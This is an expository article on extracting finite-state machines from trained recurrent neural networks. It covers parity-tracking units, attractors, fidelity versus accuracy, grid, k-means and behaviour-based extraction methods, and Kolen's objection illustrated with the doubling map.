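# Extracting finite-state machines from the activity of trained recurrent networks

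## Recurrent networks, finite-state machines and attractors

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. The memory is the set of numerical activities of the network's recurrent units, which change with every new element. A finite-state machine also processes a sequence one element at a time, but it has a fixed, finite number of states, and a table lists the next state for each current state and input symbol. Extraction is any procedure that takes a trained network and produces a finite-state machine, or a related diagram, meant to describe what the network does.

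*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the idea that recurrent networks resemble finite-state machines to work from 1989 to 1991. It describes both as moving through a space by a transition rule, with the space continuous for the network and discrete for the machine. Researchers experimented with networks trained on small grammars at about the same time as that early work.

Extraction is useful in practice because a person can read a four-state machine off a diagram but can't do the same with ten thousand weights. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, list explaining a model's decisions and debugging faulty inputs among the uses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, wanted to use extracted machines in place of a missing answer key to check how networks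 respond to slightly altered strings.

### Machines and equivalent histories

A recurrent network has the general form

h(t) = f(h(t − 1), x(t)), y(t) = g(h(t)).

Here x(t) is the input at time step t, y(t) is the output, and h(t) is the hidden vector, which contains the activities of all recurrent units at that step. Training determines the functions f and g. In the simplest common design, f multiplies the previous hidden vector and the input each by its own weight matrix, adds the results and applies tanh, which maps any number into the range between −1 and 1. The network's trajectory is the sequence of hidden vectors it passes through while processing an input sequence.

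A finite-state machine has a finite set of states, a start state, a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol, and an output for each state. If the outputs are "accept" and "reject", the machine classifies each string as accepted or rejected. A set of strings is a regular language if and only if some finite-state machine accepts exactly the strings in that set. Many papers also call the hidden vector a "state", but it is clearer to keep the word for the discrete kind.

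The test case in van Rossem and Saxe's *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) is the parity machine, which reports whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. It has two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even. A 1 moves it to the other state and a 0 leaves it where it is. It outputs 0 in Even and 1 in Odd.

A machine that computes parity needs only two states because it only has to remember whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Two input histories are equivalent if every possible continuation requires the same outputs after both. For parity, the histories 0 and 11 are equivalent because both contain an even number of 1s. Two histories can have the same output now without being equivalent. If the task is to decide whether the number of 1s is a multiple of three, the answer is no after both 1 and 11. But one more 1 gives 11 (still no) and 111 (yes), so the histories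 are not equivalent and the machine has to use different states for them.

The minimal machine for a behaviour is the one with the fewest states. By a standard theorem of automata theory, it has exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories and is unique up to the names of the states. Parity has two classes, so its minimal machine has two states. Some behaviours have infinitely many classes, so no finite-state machine can produce them. For example, to decide whether a string contains as many 0s as 1s, a device must keep a running difference that can grow without limit. Merrill and Tsilivis point to evidence that simple recurrent networks behave as finite-state devices, whereas long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a more elaborate design, can count. They warn that a machine extracted from an LSTM may be only a finite approximation to something richer.

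### One unit that tracks parity

Here is a recurrent network small enough to work out by hand. It has a single unit, so its hidden vector is one number h, and its update is

h′ = tanh(3h(1 − 2x)),

where x is 0 or 1 and h′ is the value after the update. The output is 0 if h is positive and 1 if h is negative. The factor (1 − 2x) equals 1 when x = 0 and −1 when x = 1. Starting from h = 0.5, the input sequence 1, 1, 0 produces this trajectory:

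| Input | h after the update | State of the parity machine | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.5 | Even | 0 |
| 1 | −0.905 | Odd | 1 |
| 1 | 0.991 | Even | 0 |
| 0 | 0.995 | Even | 0 |

The outputs are correct for every input sequence. Because tanh preserves the sign of its argument, an input of 0 leaves the sign of h unchanged and an input of 1 reverses it, just as the parity machine keeps its state on a 0 and switches on a 1.

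Unlike its sign, the size of h does not depend on the input x, because it follows the update |h′| = tanh(3|h|). It goes from 0.5 to 0.905, 0.991 and 0.995 and then hardly changes. After three symbols there are eight possible histories but only two possible hidden values, about +0.995 and −0.995. After twenty symbols there are more than a million histories and still only two values. The update produces two discrete states from a continuous quantity by keeping the one distinction that the task needs and discarding the rest.

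The squeezing is incomplete, though, so histories that belong to the same state can still lead to different hidden vectors. The histories 11 and 110, for example, lead to 0.991 and 0.995. As van Rossem and Saxe observe, two histories that lead to exactly the same vector can never differ in output again, so we can safely treat them as one state. But an extraction procedure usually has to group vectors that are merely similar. To do this it needs a partition, which divides the space of hidden vectors into regions and treats each region as one state. A partition yields a proper machine if all vectors in a region give the same output and each input symbol carries the whole of a region into a single region. Cutting the line at 0 meets both conditions. Cutting it at 0.93 fails the first, because 0.905 and −0.905 would share a region although their outputs differ.

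If the 3 in the update grew without limit, the two values would approach 1 and −1. Merrill and Tsilivis build on the general version of this fact, which is that a tanh network with very large weights is saturated, meaning that every unit is at 1 or −1. A saturated network with d units has at most 2^d hidden vectors, so it is a finite-state machine. Trained networks come close to saturation but don't reach it.

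Work on linear recurrent networks suggests that they need something like the factor (1 − 2x) to solve parity. In a linear network with one unit, the update multiplies h by a number, which is the eigenvalue of the recurrence. Grazzi, Siems and Zela (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, prove that linear networks of finite precision cannot solve parity if all their eigenvalues are positive. Negative eigenvalues alone are not sufficient. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) cites a proof that one class of linear networks with negative eigenvalues still fails because its multiplier does not depend on the input. The factor (1 − 2x) depends on the input and can be negative. Non-linear networks are less constrained. Van Rossem and Saxe's learned parity with a hundred ordinary units and no such factor built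 in.

### Fixed points, basins and saddles

The same network can also be described as a dynamical system, a rule that moves a point around a space. This description starts with how the network behaves when its input stays constant.

A fixed point is a hidden vector that the update maps to itself. When x stays at 0, the fixed points are the solutions of h = tanh(3h), which are 0 and two points near 0.995 and −0.995. A fixed point is stable if nearby vectors return to it, and the slope of the update at that point shows whether they do. At ±0.995 the slope is about 0.03, so a small displacement shrinks to about a thirtieth of its size each step. At 0 the slope is 3, so a displacement of 0.001 grows to 0.003, then 0.009, and the network soon approaches 0.995. The basin of attraction of a stable fixed point is the set of all vectors from which the network settles on it. The basin of 0.995 is every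 positive h, the basin of −0.995 is every negative h, and 0 is the boundary between them.

If x stays at 1, the update becomes h′ = −tanh(3h), and 0.995 and −0.995 are no longer fixed points. Instead, the network alternates between them for as long as the 1s continue. Nearby trajectories converge to this cycle, just as they converge to the fixed points when x stays at 0. An attractor is a fixed point, a cycle or a larger set towards which nearby trajectories converge.

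In a diagram of the parity machine, the symbol 0 is a loop at each of the two states, corresponding to the network's two stable fixed points under 0. The symbol 1 is a cycle through both states, corresponding to the network's attracting cycle of length two under 1. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, usually found this correspondence in their experiments. In one experiment, a machine with a cycle of five states led to an attracting cycle of period five in a network with three recurrent units.

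A network can implement a finite-state machine without attractors, but attractors make its states robust to disturbances. With 0.9 in place of the 3 in the one-unit network, the sign of h still follows parity forever, by the same argument as before. But the magnitude of h now shrinks by at least a tenth at every step. After a hundred symbols it is below 0.00002 and approaching 0, now the only fixed point. The two-state machine describes this network perfectly without noise, but a disturbance of a thousandth per step would soon scramble the sign. The original network, started at 0.5, keeps the right sign even if something pushes h by 0.4 after every update.

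A network with more than one unit can also have saddles, which are fixed points that attract in some directions and repel in others. For example, if two copies of the unit run side by side with both inputs held at 0, the point (0.995, 0) is a saddle, because a displacement in the first coordinate dies away while a displacement in the second grows. Saddles often lie on the boundary between basins, as this one does. In larger networks, a fixed point is stable if all eigenvalues of the matrix of slopes at that point are smaller than 1 in absolute value, and it is a saddle if some are smaller and some larger.

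Trajectories slow down near a saddle, so a network passing one can appear for a while to be in a stable state. Tiňo and colleagues observed this in a network with two recurrent units. They trained it on a machine with four states, A to D, each with a different output. The symbol b moves the machine to the next state, and the symbol a leaves the state unchanged. The training strings contained at most five a's in a row, and the trained network gave the correct outputs for all of them. Under repeated a, however, it had only two stable fixed points, one for A and one for D. The vectors representing B and C lay close to the basin boundary, on opposite sides of it. Repeated a's moved them first towards a saddle and then away from it, one to the fixed point for D and the other to the fixed point for A. The outputs stayed correct for up to eight a's after b and up to ten after bb, and then became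 incorrect. A network with three recurrent units, trained on the same machine, formed four stable fixed points.

### With and without input

The discussion of fixed points so far assumed a constant input, but real inputs change. A network's autonomous dynamics are the movements of its hidden vector while the input stays at zero, whereas its dynamics under input are the movements while an actual sequence drives it. When the input comes from a finite alphabet, the dynamics under input can be described by a set of maps, one per symbol, and the sequence determines which map applies at each step. Ashwin and Ceni (2023) study networks in this form in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*.

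Ashwin and Ceni define the echo index as the number of distinct stable trajectories that a network can settle on under a given input sequence, depending on where it starts. For the parity unit, the index is two for every sequence, because starting on the other side of 0 produces the mirror image of the whole trajectory. More generally, they find that the index equals the number of attractors without input when inputs are weak, and falls to one when inputs are strong, so that the starting point no longer affects where the network settles. Between these extremes, it depends on details of the sequence, such as how many times each symbol repeats. They also construct two maps that each have a single fixed point attracting every starting point, but that produce infinitely many stable fixed points when applied in turn. Knowing the attractors under each symbol may therefore not be enough to determine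 what happens when the symbols alternate.

The autonomous dynamics can also mislead for a simpler reason, which is that zero input may not represent any symbol. In the parity unit, zero input is the symbol 0, but many networks give each symbol its own input unit, so an input of all zeros is not a symbol. The networks of Tiňo and colleagues are of this type. Their update passes sums of products of hidden and input activities through a function that returns 0.5 for a sum of zero, so with zero input all recurrent units jump to 0.5 in one step. Someone who looked only at the autonomous dynamics would find one fixed point and no memory, even though the network can implement a machine with several states when it receives symbols. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes a less trivial case, in which trained networks have a single fixed point without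 input but several distinct regions where trajectories linger under random input.

When a task consists of brief pulses separated by long silences, it is natural to study the network's autonomous dynamics, which describe how its activity evolves without input. In an attractor graph, the nodes are the attractors of these dynamics and the edges are the switches between them that inputs can cause.

### Fidelity and accuracy

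Wang and colleagues define two scores that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of test sequences that a machine or network answers correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the extracted machine gives the same output as the network, whether or not that output is correct.

Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 strings right. A machine that copies all the network's answers, including its errors, has a fidelity of 1 and an accuracy of 0.9. A machine that solves the task perfectly has a fidelity of 0.9 and an accuracy of 1. The copy describes the network better, even though it is less accurate on the task.

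A network's accuracy and the fidelity of the machine extracted from it can differ much more widely. Wang and colleagues trained networks on a language of strings made of a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty, and they deliberately flipped a few training labels. One network, which multiplies the input and the hidden vector together, reached an accuracy of 0.99. The machine they extracted from it had a fidelity of only 0.40, so it agreed with the network less often than a fair coin would have. This was a single trial, and the extraction was at least partly at fault, since a finer partition raised the fidelity.

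The four-state example of Tiňo and colleagues shows the opposite error. They note that an extraction using only short strings can return the correct four-state machine from a network that fails on long runs of a. The machine's accuracy is then perfect. Its fidelity is also perfect on short strings but drops on exactly the strings where the network fails.

An extracted machine's agreement with its network depends on the test strings, so a high agreement rate can be misleading. For example, only one of the 1,024 binary strings of length ten belongs to the language of repetitions of the string 10, so a one-state machine that rejects everything agrees with a perfect network on 99.9% of them. When Merrill and Tsilivis built their machines, they drew each string either from the language or at random, with equal probability, which avoids the most extreme cases of this problem.

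### Four claims about an extracted machine

People who publish an extracted machine may be claiming any of four things: that it matches the network's outputs on the strings they tried; that it predicts the outputs on new strings, including longer ones; that its states correspond to real divisions of the space of hidden vectors; or that its transitions cause the network's behaviour.

It is easy to build a finite-state machine that perfectly matches any network's recorded outputs, by creating one state for each distinct prefix of the recorded strings and labelling it with the network's output at that point. For all binary strings up to length ten, the resulting tree has 2,047 states. Its last layer has no outgoing transitions, so the machine gives no output for a string of length eleven.

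Comparing an extracted machine's predictions with the network's outputs is a real test, but agreement on short strings does not guarantee agreement on longer ones. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network on all strings up to length ten, and it computed parity correctly on strings up to length 10,000. Other networks, trained with less data or larger initial weights, fitted their training strings just as well but scored 0.5, the level of chance, on strings of length 100. No test at the training lengths would have separated the two groups. For the parity unit, the argument about signs covers strings of every length, but trained networks seldom allow such a proof. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) accordingly aims for a machine that is "observably equivalent" to the network, and describes exact agreement on all strings as a much harder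 goal.

A finite-state machine can predict every output of a network without fully describing its hidden states. For example, a network might count 1s modulo four but report only whether the count is even. Its minimal machine has two states, but its hidden vectors fall into four groups, which the network visits in turn as it reads 1s. Van Rossem and Saxe found something similar in practice. The machine they read directly off their network's hidden vectors had far more than two states, and it became the parity machine only after they merged the redundant ones. The merged machine correctly summarizes what the network computes, but it omits distinctions between hidden states that a procedure looking only at outputs could never have found.

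Testing the claim about causes requires intervening on the activity or the weights and checking whether behaviour changes as the machine predicts. In the parity unit, changing h from 0.991 to −0.991 in the middle of a string flips every later output, as if the machine had jumped from Even to Odd. Setting h to 0.2 instead, a large change that stays on the same side of 0, alters no later output.

Observation alone cannot replace this step. If the network had a second unit k, with the update k′ = tanh(3h(1 − 2x)) and the same starting value as h, the two units would always have equal activities. If nothing else in the network depended on k, reversing its sign would change none of the outputs. Yet an extraction procedure that divided the hidden space by the sign of k would return the parity machine with a fidelity of 1 on strings of every length.

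## Clustering the hidden states of networks trained on small grammars

The earliest attempts to find finite-state machines inside trained networks relied on observation alone. In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained a network on strings from a small grammar, a diagram of nodes joined by arrows that each carry a letter. Any path from the start node to the end node spells a grammatical string. Each of the five letters appears on two arrows and is followed by different letters in each place, so the current letter alone does not determine which letters may come next. The network had three hidden units and was trained to predict each next letter in 60,000 random grammatical strings of 3 to 30 letters.

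The researchers counted a string as accepted if the network had predicted every letter in it with an activity above 0.3. On 70,000 random strings the network made no mistakes. Only 0.3% of those strings were grammatical, so a network that rejected everything would have scored 99.7%. But the network also accepted every string in a separate set of 20,000 grammatical strings, and predicted correctly throughout strings of more than a hundred letters.

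Cleeremans and colleagues then recorded the hidden vectors and ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which builds a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar vectors or groups. The large branches matched the nodes of the grammar. Vectors that followed different letters lay in the same branch if those letters led to the same node. Within each branch, however, the vectors were further divided by the path that led to the node. At one node, strings ending in VV, PS, XS and SXS formed separate small groups, although these histories are equivalent.

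Such leftover distinctions can become useful when the task changes. If strings are limited to eight letters, two different letters may follow TSSXXV but only one may follow TSSSXXV, because the longer prefix leaves room for fewer letters. A network with 15 hidden units learned this from 21 of the 43 legal strings. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already reported that the hidden vectors encode information about the entire path to the extent that it matters for prediction.

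The match between clusters and nodes also depended on network size. Cleeremans and colleagues found it only in networks with few hidden units. Networks with more units than they needed passed the same string tests, but their clusters tended to match the grammar's arrows instead of its nodes.

A network does not always learn the whole grammar. In another experiment, the last letter of each string depended on the first, and the letters between them were unrelated to either. After training on 2.4 million letters, a network with 15 hidden units still predicted both possible endings, whatever the first letter had been. The grammar's minimal machine has to distinguish the two cases, so it would have described this network incorrectly. When the researchers made the middle letters depend slightly on the first one, the network chose the correct ending in 66.9% of trials.

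### Cutting the hidden space into cells

A cluster tree is not yet a finite-state machine because it has no transitions. Giles and colleagues added a way to find them in 1992. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) described the full procedure and added a rule for choosing among its results. The networks had units with activities between 0 and 1, and a network accepted a string if the activity of one designated unit was above 0.5.

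1. Cut the range of each unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this divides the hidden space into q^N cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the network's start vector the start state, and label it "accept" or "reject" according to the network's output there.
3. Feed the network each input symbol in turn from that vector, and note the cell in which each new vector lands.
4. If the cell is new, create a state for it and keep the vector as its representative. If the cell already has a state, add only the transition.
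5. Repeat from the representative of each new state, in the order in which the states appeared (a breadth-first search), until every state has a transition for every symbol.
6. Merge equivalent states with a standard algorithm, which yields the minimal machine.
7. Start with q = 2 and raise q by one until the resulting machine classifies all the training strings correctly.

A network with eight units and q = 3 has 6,561 cells, but the search computes only one network update for each symbol at each state it creates. A single vector therefore represents its whole cell, and the procedure does not detect whether another vector in that cell would lead to a different cell on the same symbol.

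The one-unit parity network, with the update h′ = tanh(3h(1 − 2x)) and the start value 0.5, is a simple example. The unit's value ranges from −1 to 1, so q = 2 splits the range at 0. The start value lies in the upper cell. From there, an input of 0 leads to 0.905, in the same cell, and an input of 1 leads to −0.905, in the lower cell, which becomes the second state. From −0.905, a 0 leads to −0.991, in the lower cell, and a 1 leads to 0.991, in the upper cell. Both cells now have all their transitions, and the result is the parity machine.

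With q = 5, each cell is 0.4 wide and the search finds three states:

| State | Cell | Representative | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.905 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 to −0.6 | −0.905 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

States 1 and 2 have the same output and the same transitions, so the merging step combines them and returns the parity machine again. The search never reaches the other two cells.

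A finer partition can also produce a worse machine than a coarse one. If the same network starts at 0.1 and q is 3, the middle cell runs from −0.33 to 0.33. Input 0 leads to 0.29 and input 1 leads to −0.29, both in the middle cell, so the search stops with a single state that always outputs 0. This machine is wrong on the training string 1. With q = 2, the procedure returns the correct machine from the same start.

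Omlin and Giles illustrate the procedure with a two-unit network that accepts strings without three consecutive 0s. With q = 3, the search reaches six of the nine cells, and merging reduces the six states to the minimal machine, which has four.

They tested the rule for choosing q on a language defined by a random ten-state machine. They trained 25 networks with eight units on each of five training sets, extracted machines with q from 2 to 10, and discarded those that misclassified any training string. Among the remaining machines, the one with the smallest q always had the fewest states. The average error rates on new strings included these:

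| Training strings | Length of test strings | Network | Machine with smallest q | Other consistent machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | up to 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | up to 15 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 4.93% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | up to 15 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 38.63% |

Omlin and Giles treat the small machine's greater accuracy as a success, which it is for someone who wants to learn the language. The machine is less good as a description of the network. If the network errs on 4.59% of long strings and the machine on 0.02%, the two must disagree on at least 4.57% of them. With 300 training strings, they disagree on at least 13.5%. The selection rule contributes to this disagreement because it compares machines with the training labels and never with the network's own answers. It therefore selects for accuracy,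 and an accurate machine matches the network only to the extent that the network is accurate too.

### The Tomita languages and k-means

Many researchers adopted seven languages over the symbols 0 and 1, proposed by Masaru Tomita in 1982, as common test cases for comparing extraction methods. In the table, a star means "repeated any number of times, including none". The state counts include a state from which no continuation can lead to acceptance, if the language needs one.

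| Language | Accepted strings | States in the minimal machine | Accepted strings of length ten, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1* | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (10)* | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | An odd run of 1s is never followed by an odd run of 0s | 5 | 312 |
| 4 | No 000 anywhere | 4 | 504 |
| 5 | Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | 512 |
| 6 | Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 342 |
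| 7 | 0\*1\*0\*1\* | 5 | 176 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used all seven grammars to study how reliable extraction is. They replaced the fixed grid with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. Each of the k clusters became a state. For each state and symbol, they counted which states the network's vectors moved to next and kept only the most frequent one, then minimised the resulting machine.

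For each language, they trained ten networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. Each network had a different random start vector, partly in response to Kolen's argument that tiny differences between start vectors can grow and spoil an extraction. They ran k-means on each network with every k from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per language. They counted an extraction as a success if the extracted machine classified every test string correctly. The success rate was 100% for language 1 and 50% for language 3, and averaged 75% over the seven languages.

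These rates understate what a careful user would achieve, since they include values of k that are too small. No machine with three or four states can recognise language 3, so two of the thirteen settings were bound to fail. The training strings also had a minimum length, and the extracted machines used additional states to enforce it: six for language 3 and seven for language 7. With k above about eight, accuracy was much higher and varied little between start vectors. Extraction also worked over a wider range of k for larger networks. For language 3, extraction from networks with five hidden units failed at every k tried.

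All ten networks for each language classified the test strings perfectly, so a machine that was correct on strings of up to 15 symbols also agreed with its network on them. On longer strings, a correct machine could disagree with its network almost every time. One network trained on language 4 was fully accurate on short strings but scored 0.0078 on strings of 200 symbols, while the machine extracted from it scored 1, so the two agreed on fewer than one in a hundred of these strings. (The table labels these scores as errors, but the text reports them as accuracies.) Nearly every random string of that length contains 000 and so falls outside language 4, which means the network must have accepted almost all the strings it should have rejected.

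Wang and colleagues suggest using extracted machines to make up for networks' weakness on long sequences. This is a reasonable engineering proposal, but it depends on the machine behaving differently from the network.

### Splitting states only where predictions fail

Grids and k-means both divide the hidden space by distance, but the distance between two vectors may not reflect how similarly they behave. Henrik Jacobsson's algorithm CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor) instead divides the space by how the vectors behave. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, describes a version for machines whose output depends on the current state.

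The algorithm begins with recorded trajectories and a single state that contains every hidden vector. It counts how often each output and transition occurs, which gives a probabilistic machine. If a state has more than one output, the algorithm labels its vectors by output and divides the region to separate the labels. If the output is determined but the next state is not, it picks the input symbol whose next state is most uncertain, labels the vectors by the state they go to, and divides the region in the same way. After each round of splitting, it merges states that no recorded continuation distinguishes. It stops when every probability is 0 or 1.

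Suppose a network decides whether the number of 1s so far is a multiple of three. The initial state contains vectors with both outputs, so it splits into "yes" and "no". After another 1, some vectors in "no" lead to "yes" and others stay in "no", so that state splits too. The machine now has three states and no uncertainty, so the algorithm stops. A grid would have found the same three regions directly only with a lucky choice of q, and would usually have divided the rest of the space as well.

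The advantage grows with the number of units. Jacobsson and colleagues applied the algorithm to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in simple English-like sentences. Even q = 2 would divide such a space into 2^1000 cells. The algorithm's first split produced a machine with five states, and the next round produced one with seven. The five-state machine gave a small probability to the sentence ending too early after "woman", a mistake the network never made. The intermediate machines are therefore approximate, and stopping early to keep the diagram small means accepting such errors.

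The stopping rule guarantees determinism only on the recorded data, which in this experiment came from 200 sentences of one form. Missing data also makes merging risky. If the recordings contain no continuation from some state, nothing distinguishes it from any other state with the same output. Merging may then join two states that are known to differ, because each is compatible with the state that has no recorded continuation. Jacobsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that their merging rule worked in these experiments, though it will not always work.

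### Do hidden vectors cluster by state?

Grid and k-means extraction require vectors for the same state to lie close together and apart from those of other states. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, called this the clustering hypothesis and tested it on 59 regular languages. They trained LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs, a relative of the LSTM), and simple recurrent networks with two kinds of unit. Of 1,416 networks, they kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate.

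They ran each network and the language's minimal machine side by side on the same strings and labelled every hidden vector with the machine's state at that moment. Then they clustered the vectors without using the labels and checked whether each cluster contained only one label. Their measure, called ambiguity, is

amb = −Σ p(s) log_n p(s),

where p(s) is the share of the cluster's vectors with label s, and n is the number of states. Ambiguity is 0 if all vectors in the cluster have the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly mixed. With two states and a nine-to-one mixture, it is 0.47. The researchers called a clustering perfect if every cluster had an ambiguity of 0.

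| Number of k-means clusters | Networks with perfect clustering | Mean ambiguity, weighted by cluster size |
|---|---|---|
| n | 49 (4%) | 0.395 |
| 2n | 209 (15%) | 0.200 |
| 4n | 432 (32%) | 0.068 |
| 6n | 629 (47%) | 0.032 |
| 8n | 783 (58%) | 0.018 |

The hypothesis in its simplest form, with one cluster per state, is false for nearly all these networks, at least with k-means. With eight clusters per state, it holds perfectly for a little over half of them and approximately for most of the others, although the worst case had an ambiguity of 0.67. This fits with earlier work. Cleeremans and colleagues found in 1989 that networks with spare units grouped their vectors by arrow, and the networks that Muškardin and colleagues built by hand to implement given machines also had one cluster for each combination of state and input symbol. Several clusters per state are to be expected here, since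 the languages had up to six symbols. These extra clusters don't harm an extraction, because minimisation merges them afterwards, but clusters that mix states do, because merging can't separate the states again.

Pure clusters are easy to get if they are small enough, since a cluster with a single vector has an ambiguity of 0 by definition. Another algorithm, mean shift, scored best in the study, with perfect scores for 1,331 networks at its finest setting. But it used as many as 1,448 clusters for roughly 2,500 vectors, and the researchers discount the result.

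Logistic regression, which was given the state labels, separated the states perfectly with flat boundaries in 1,235 networks. The hidden vectors therefore nearly always contain the machine's state in an accessible form, even where k-means cannot find it. However, this result is not directly useful for extraction, because someone trying to discover an unknown machine doesn't have the labels.

Zeng, Goodman and Smyth reported in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (1993) that networks of the kind Omlin and Giles used do form clusters, but that the learned states become unstable as test strings grow longer. The weak version of the parity unit, with 0.9 in place of 3, is an extreme case. Its positive and negative values both shrink towards 0, where a clustering algorithm that groups by distance would hardly separate them.

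Muškardin and colleagues found that ambiguity stays constant on sequences of 100 to 200 symbols if the network remains accurate on them. In the three networks they followed during training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. Ambiguous clusters and wrong answers thus seem to occur together, and a machine extracted from short strings is least trustworthy for networks that fail on long ones.

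In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) extended the study from regular languages to languages such as balanced brackets, which require a memory of unlimited depth. They found clustering substantially less accurate on these languages and concluded that it is not a reliable way to simplify networks that process natural language.

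### Training networks so that clusters form

Ordinary training doesn't always produce stable clusters, so Zeng, Goodman and Smyth changed it to force the activities onto discrete values. As Omlin and Giles describe the method, the network classifies strings with a step function that limits each unit to q values, while training still uses the original smooth function to compute the weight changes. The discrete values keep the hidden vectors from drifting between states. Omlin and Giles object that this constraint may make it harder to learn languages that an ordinary network learns readily.

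*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* applies the same idea to real data. A transducer is a finite-state machine that rewrites a string as it reads it, producing output with every transition. The method aligns each input string with its output, letter by letter, then trains a simple recurrent network to produce each piece of output from the current hidden vector and the next input symbol. Every hidden vector therefore receives direct feedback, whereas in an accept-or-reject task feedback usually comes only at the end of the string.

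Training also penalises the spectral norm of the weight matrices, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A small norm makes nearby hidden vectors converge, ideally to fixed points that can serve as states. But if every update of a tanh network shrinks all distances by a fixed factor, the effects of older symbols fade and only recent ones matter.

After training, k-means groups the hidden vectors from the training strings and from additional artificial strings. If a cluster contains many vectors with different outputs or different next states for the same symbol, a classifier learns to separate them, splitting the cluster into two or more states. The method drops rare conflicting transitions.

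The resulting transducers turned dictionary forms into inflected words, such as "run" into "runs", with accuracies between 0.38 and 0.99 depending on the language. In Cebuano and Tajik they matched handwritten transducers that had each taken about forty hours to write. Accuracy for converting spelling to pronunciation was only 0.06 to 0.60. The network reads from left to right, so at the first letter it can't distinguish the "c" in "cat" from the "c" in "cent".

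The changes to training imply that ordinary networks don't reliably learn hidden vectors suitable for extraction. It is less clear how much each change helps. The transduction objective was meant to produce better-separated vectors than accept-or-reject training, but a comparison on four datasets showed no consistent advantage. The main ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component at a time, don't isolate the effect of the spectral penalty.

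Even with both changes, the method needs a step for splitting clusters that mix states. It also produces large machines. The Cebuano transducer has 280 states, while the handwritten one with the same accuracy has 30. The reported scores compare the transducers' output with correct answers, so they don't show how closely the transducers follow the networks they came from.

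## Kolen's objection that the observer creates the machine, and Casey's theorem

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen disputed the assumption behind grid and clustering methods, that a trained network works like a finite-state machine and the only difficulty is finding the machine. He argued that hidden vectors in the same cell can have very different futures, and that the kind of machine a researcher finds depends on how the researcher observes the network.

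### Nearby vectors with different futures

Kolen starts from the standard definition of a state as a set of equivalent histories. Grids and clustering algorithms group vectors by distance instead, and the two criteria agree only if nearby vectors have the same future.

In some systems, vectors that begin close together move apart exponentially but never leave a bounded attractor. This sensitivity to initial conditions is a defining feature of chaos. If a network has it, even a very small cell contains vectors that later pass into different cells on the same inputs. The extracted machine then has several possible next states for the same state and symbol, so it is non-deterministic even though the network is deterministic.

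A system with a single number and no input is enough to show this. The doubling map doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, giving 2x mod 1. Kolen uses this map as one of his illustrations and cuts the interval into thirds, but a single cut at one half makes the arithmetic easier. The observer writes L if x is below 0.5 and R otherwise.

| Step | Start at 0.20 | Record | Start at 0.21 | Record | Distance |
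|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | L | 0.21 | L | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.40 | L | 0.42 | L | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.80 | R | 0.84 | R | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.60 | R | 0.68 | R | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.20 | L | 0.36 | L | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.40 | L | 0.72 | R | 0.32 |

The records match for five steps and differ at the sixth. Because the distance doubles at each step, starting points a thousand times closer together would delay the difference by only about ten steps.

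The map stretches the left half over the whole interval, so either L or R can follow L. A finer partition does not remove this ambiguity. With four equal cells, the map stretches each one over two cells, and with 1,024 cells each one still has two successors.

The search that Omlin and Giles used would hide the problem because it follows only one representative vector per cell. If that vector is 0.20, the map leads to 0.40, in the same cell, so the search would stop with one state that always outputs L. If it is 0.30, the map leads to 0.60 and then back to the left half, which gives two alternating states. Both machines are deterministic, and both make a wrong prediction within four steps.

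Exact machines exist for some starting points, but their sizes are very different. The record from 0.20 repeats LLRR forever, so four states are enough. The record from 0.21 settles after two steps into a pattern that repeats every twenty steps, which takes 22 states. The record from an irrational starting point never becomes periodic, so no finite-state machine can produce it.

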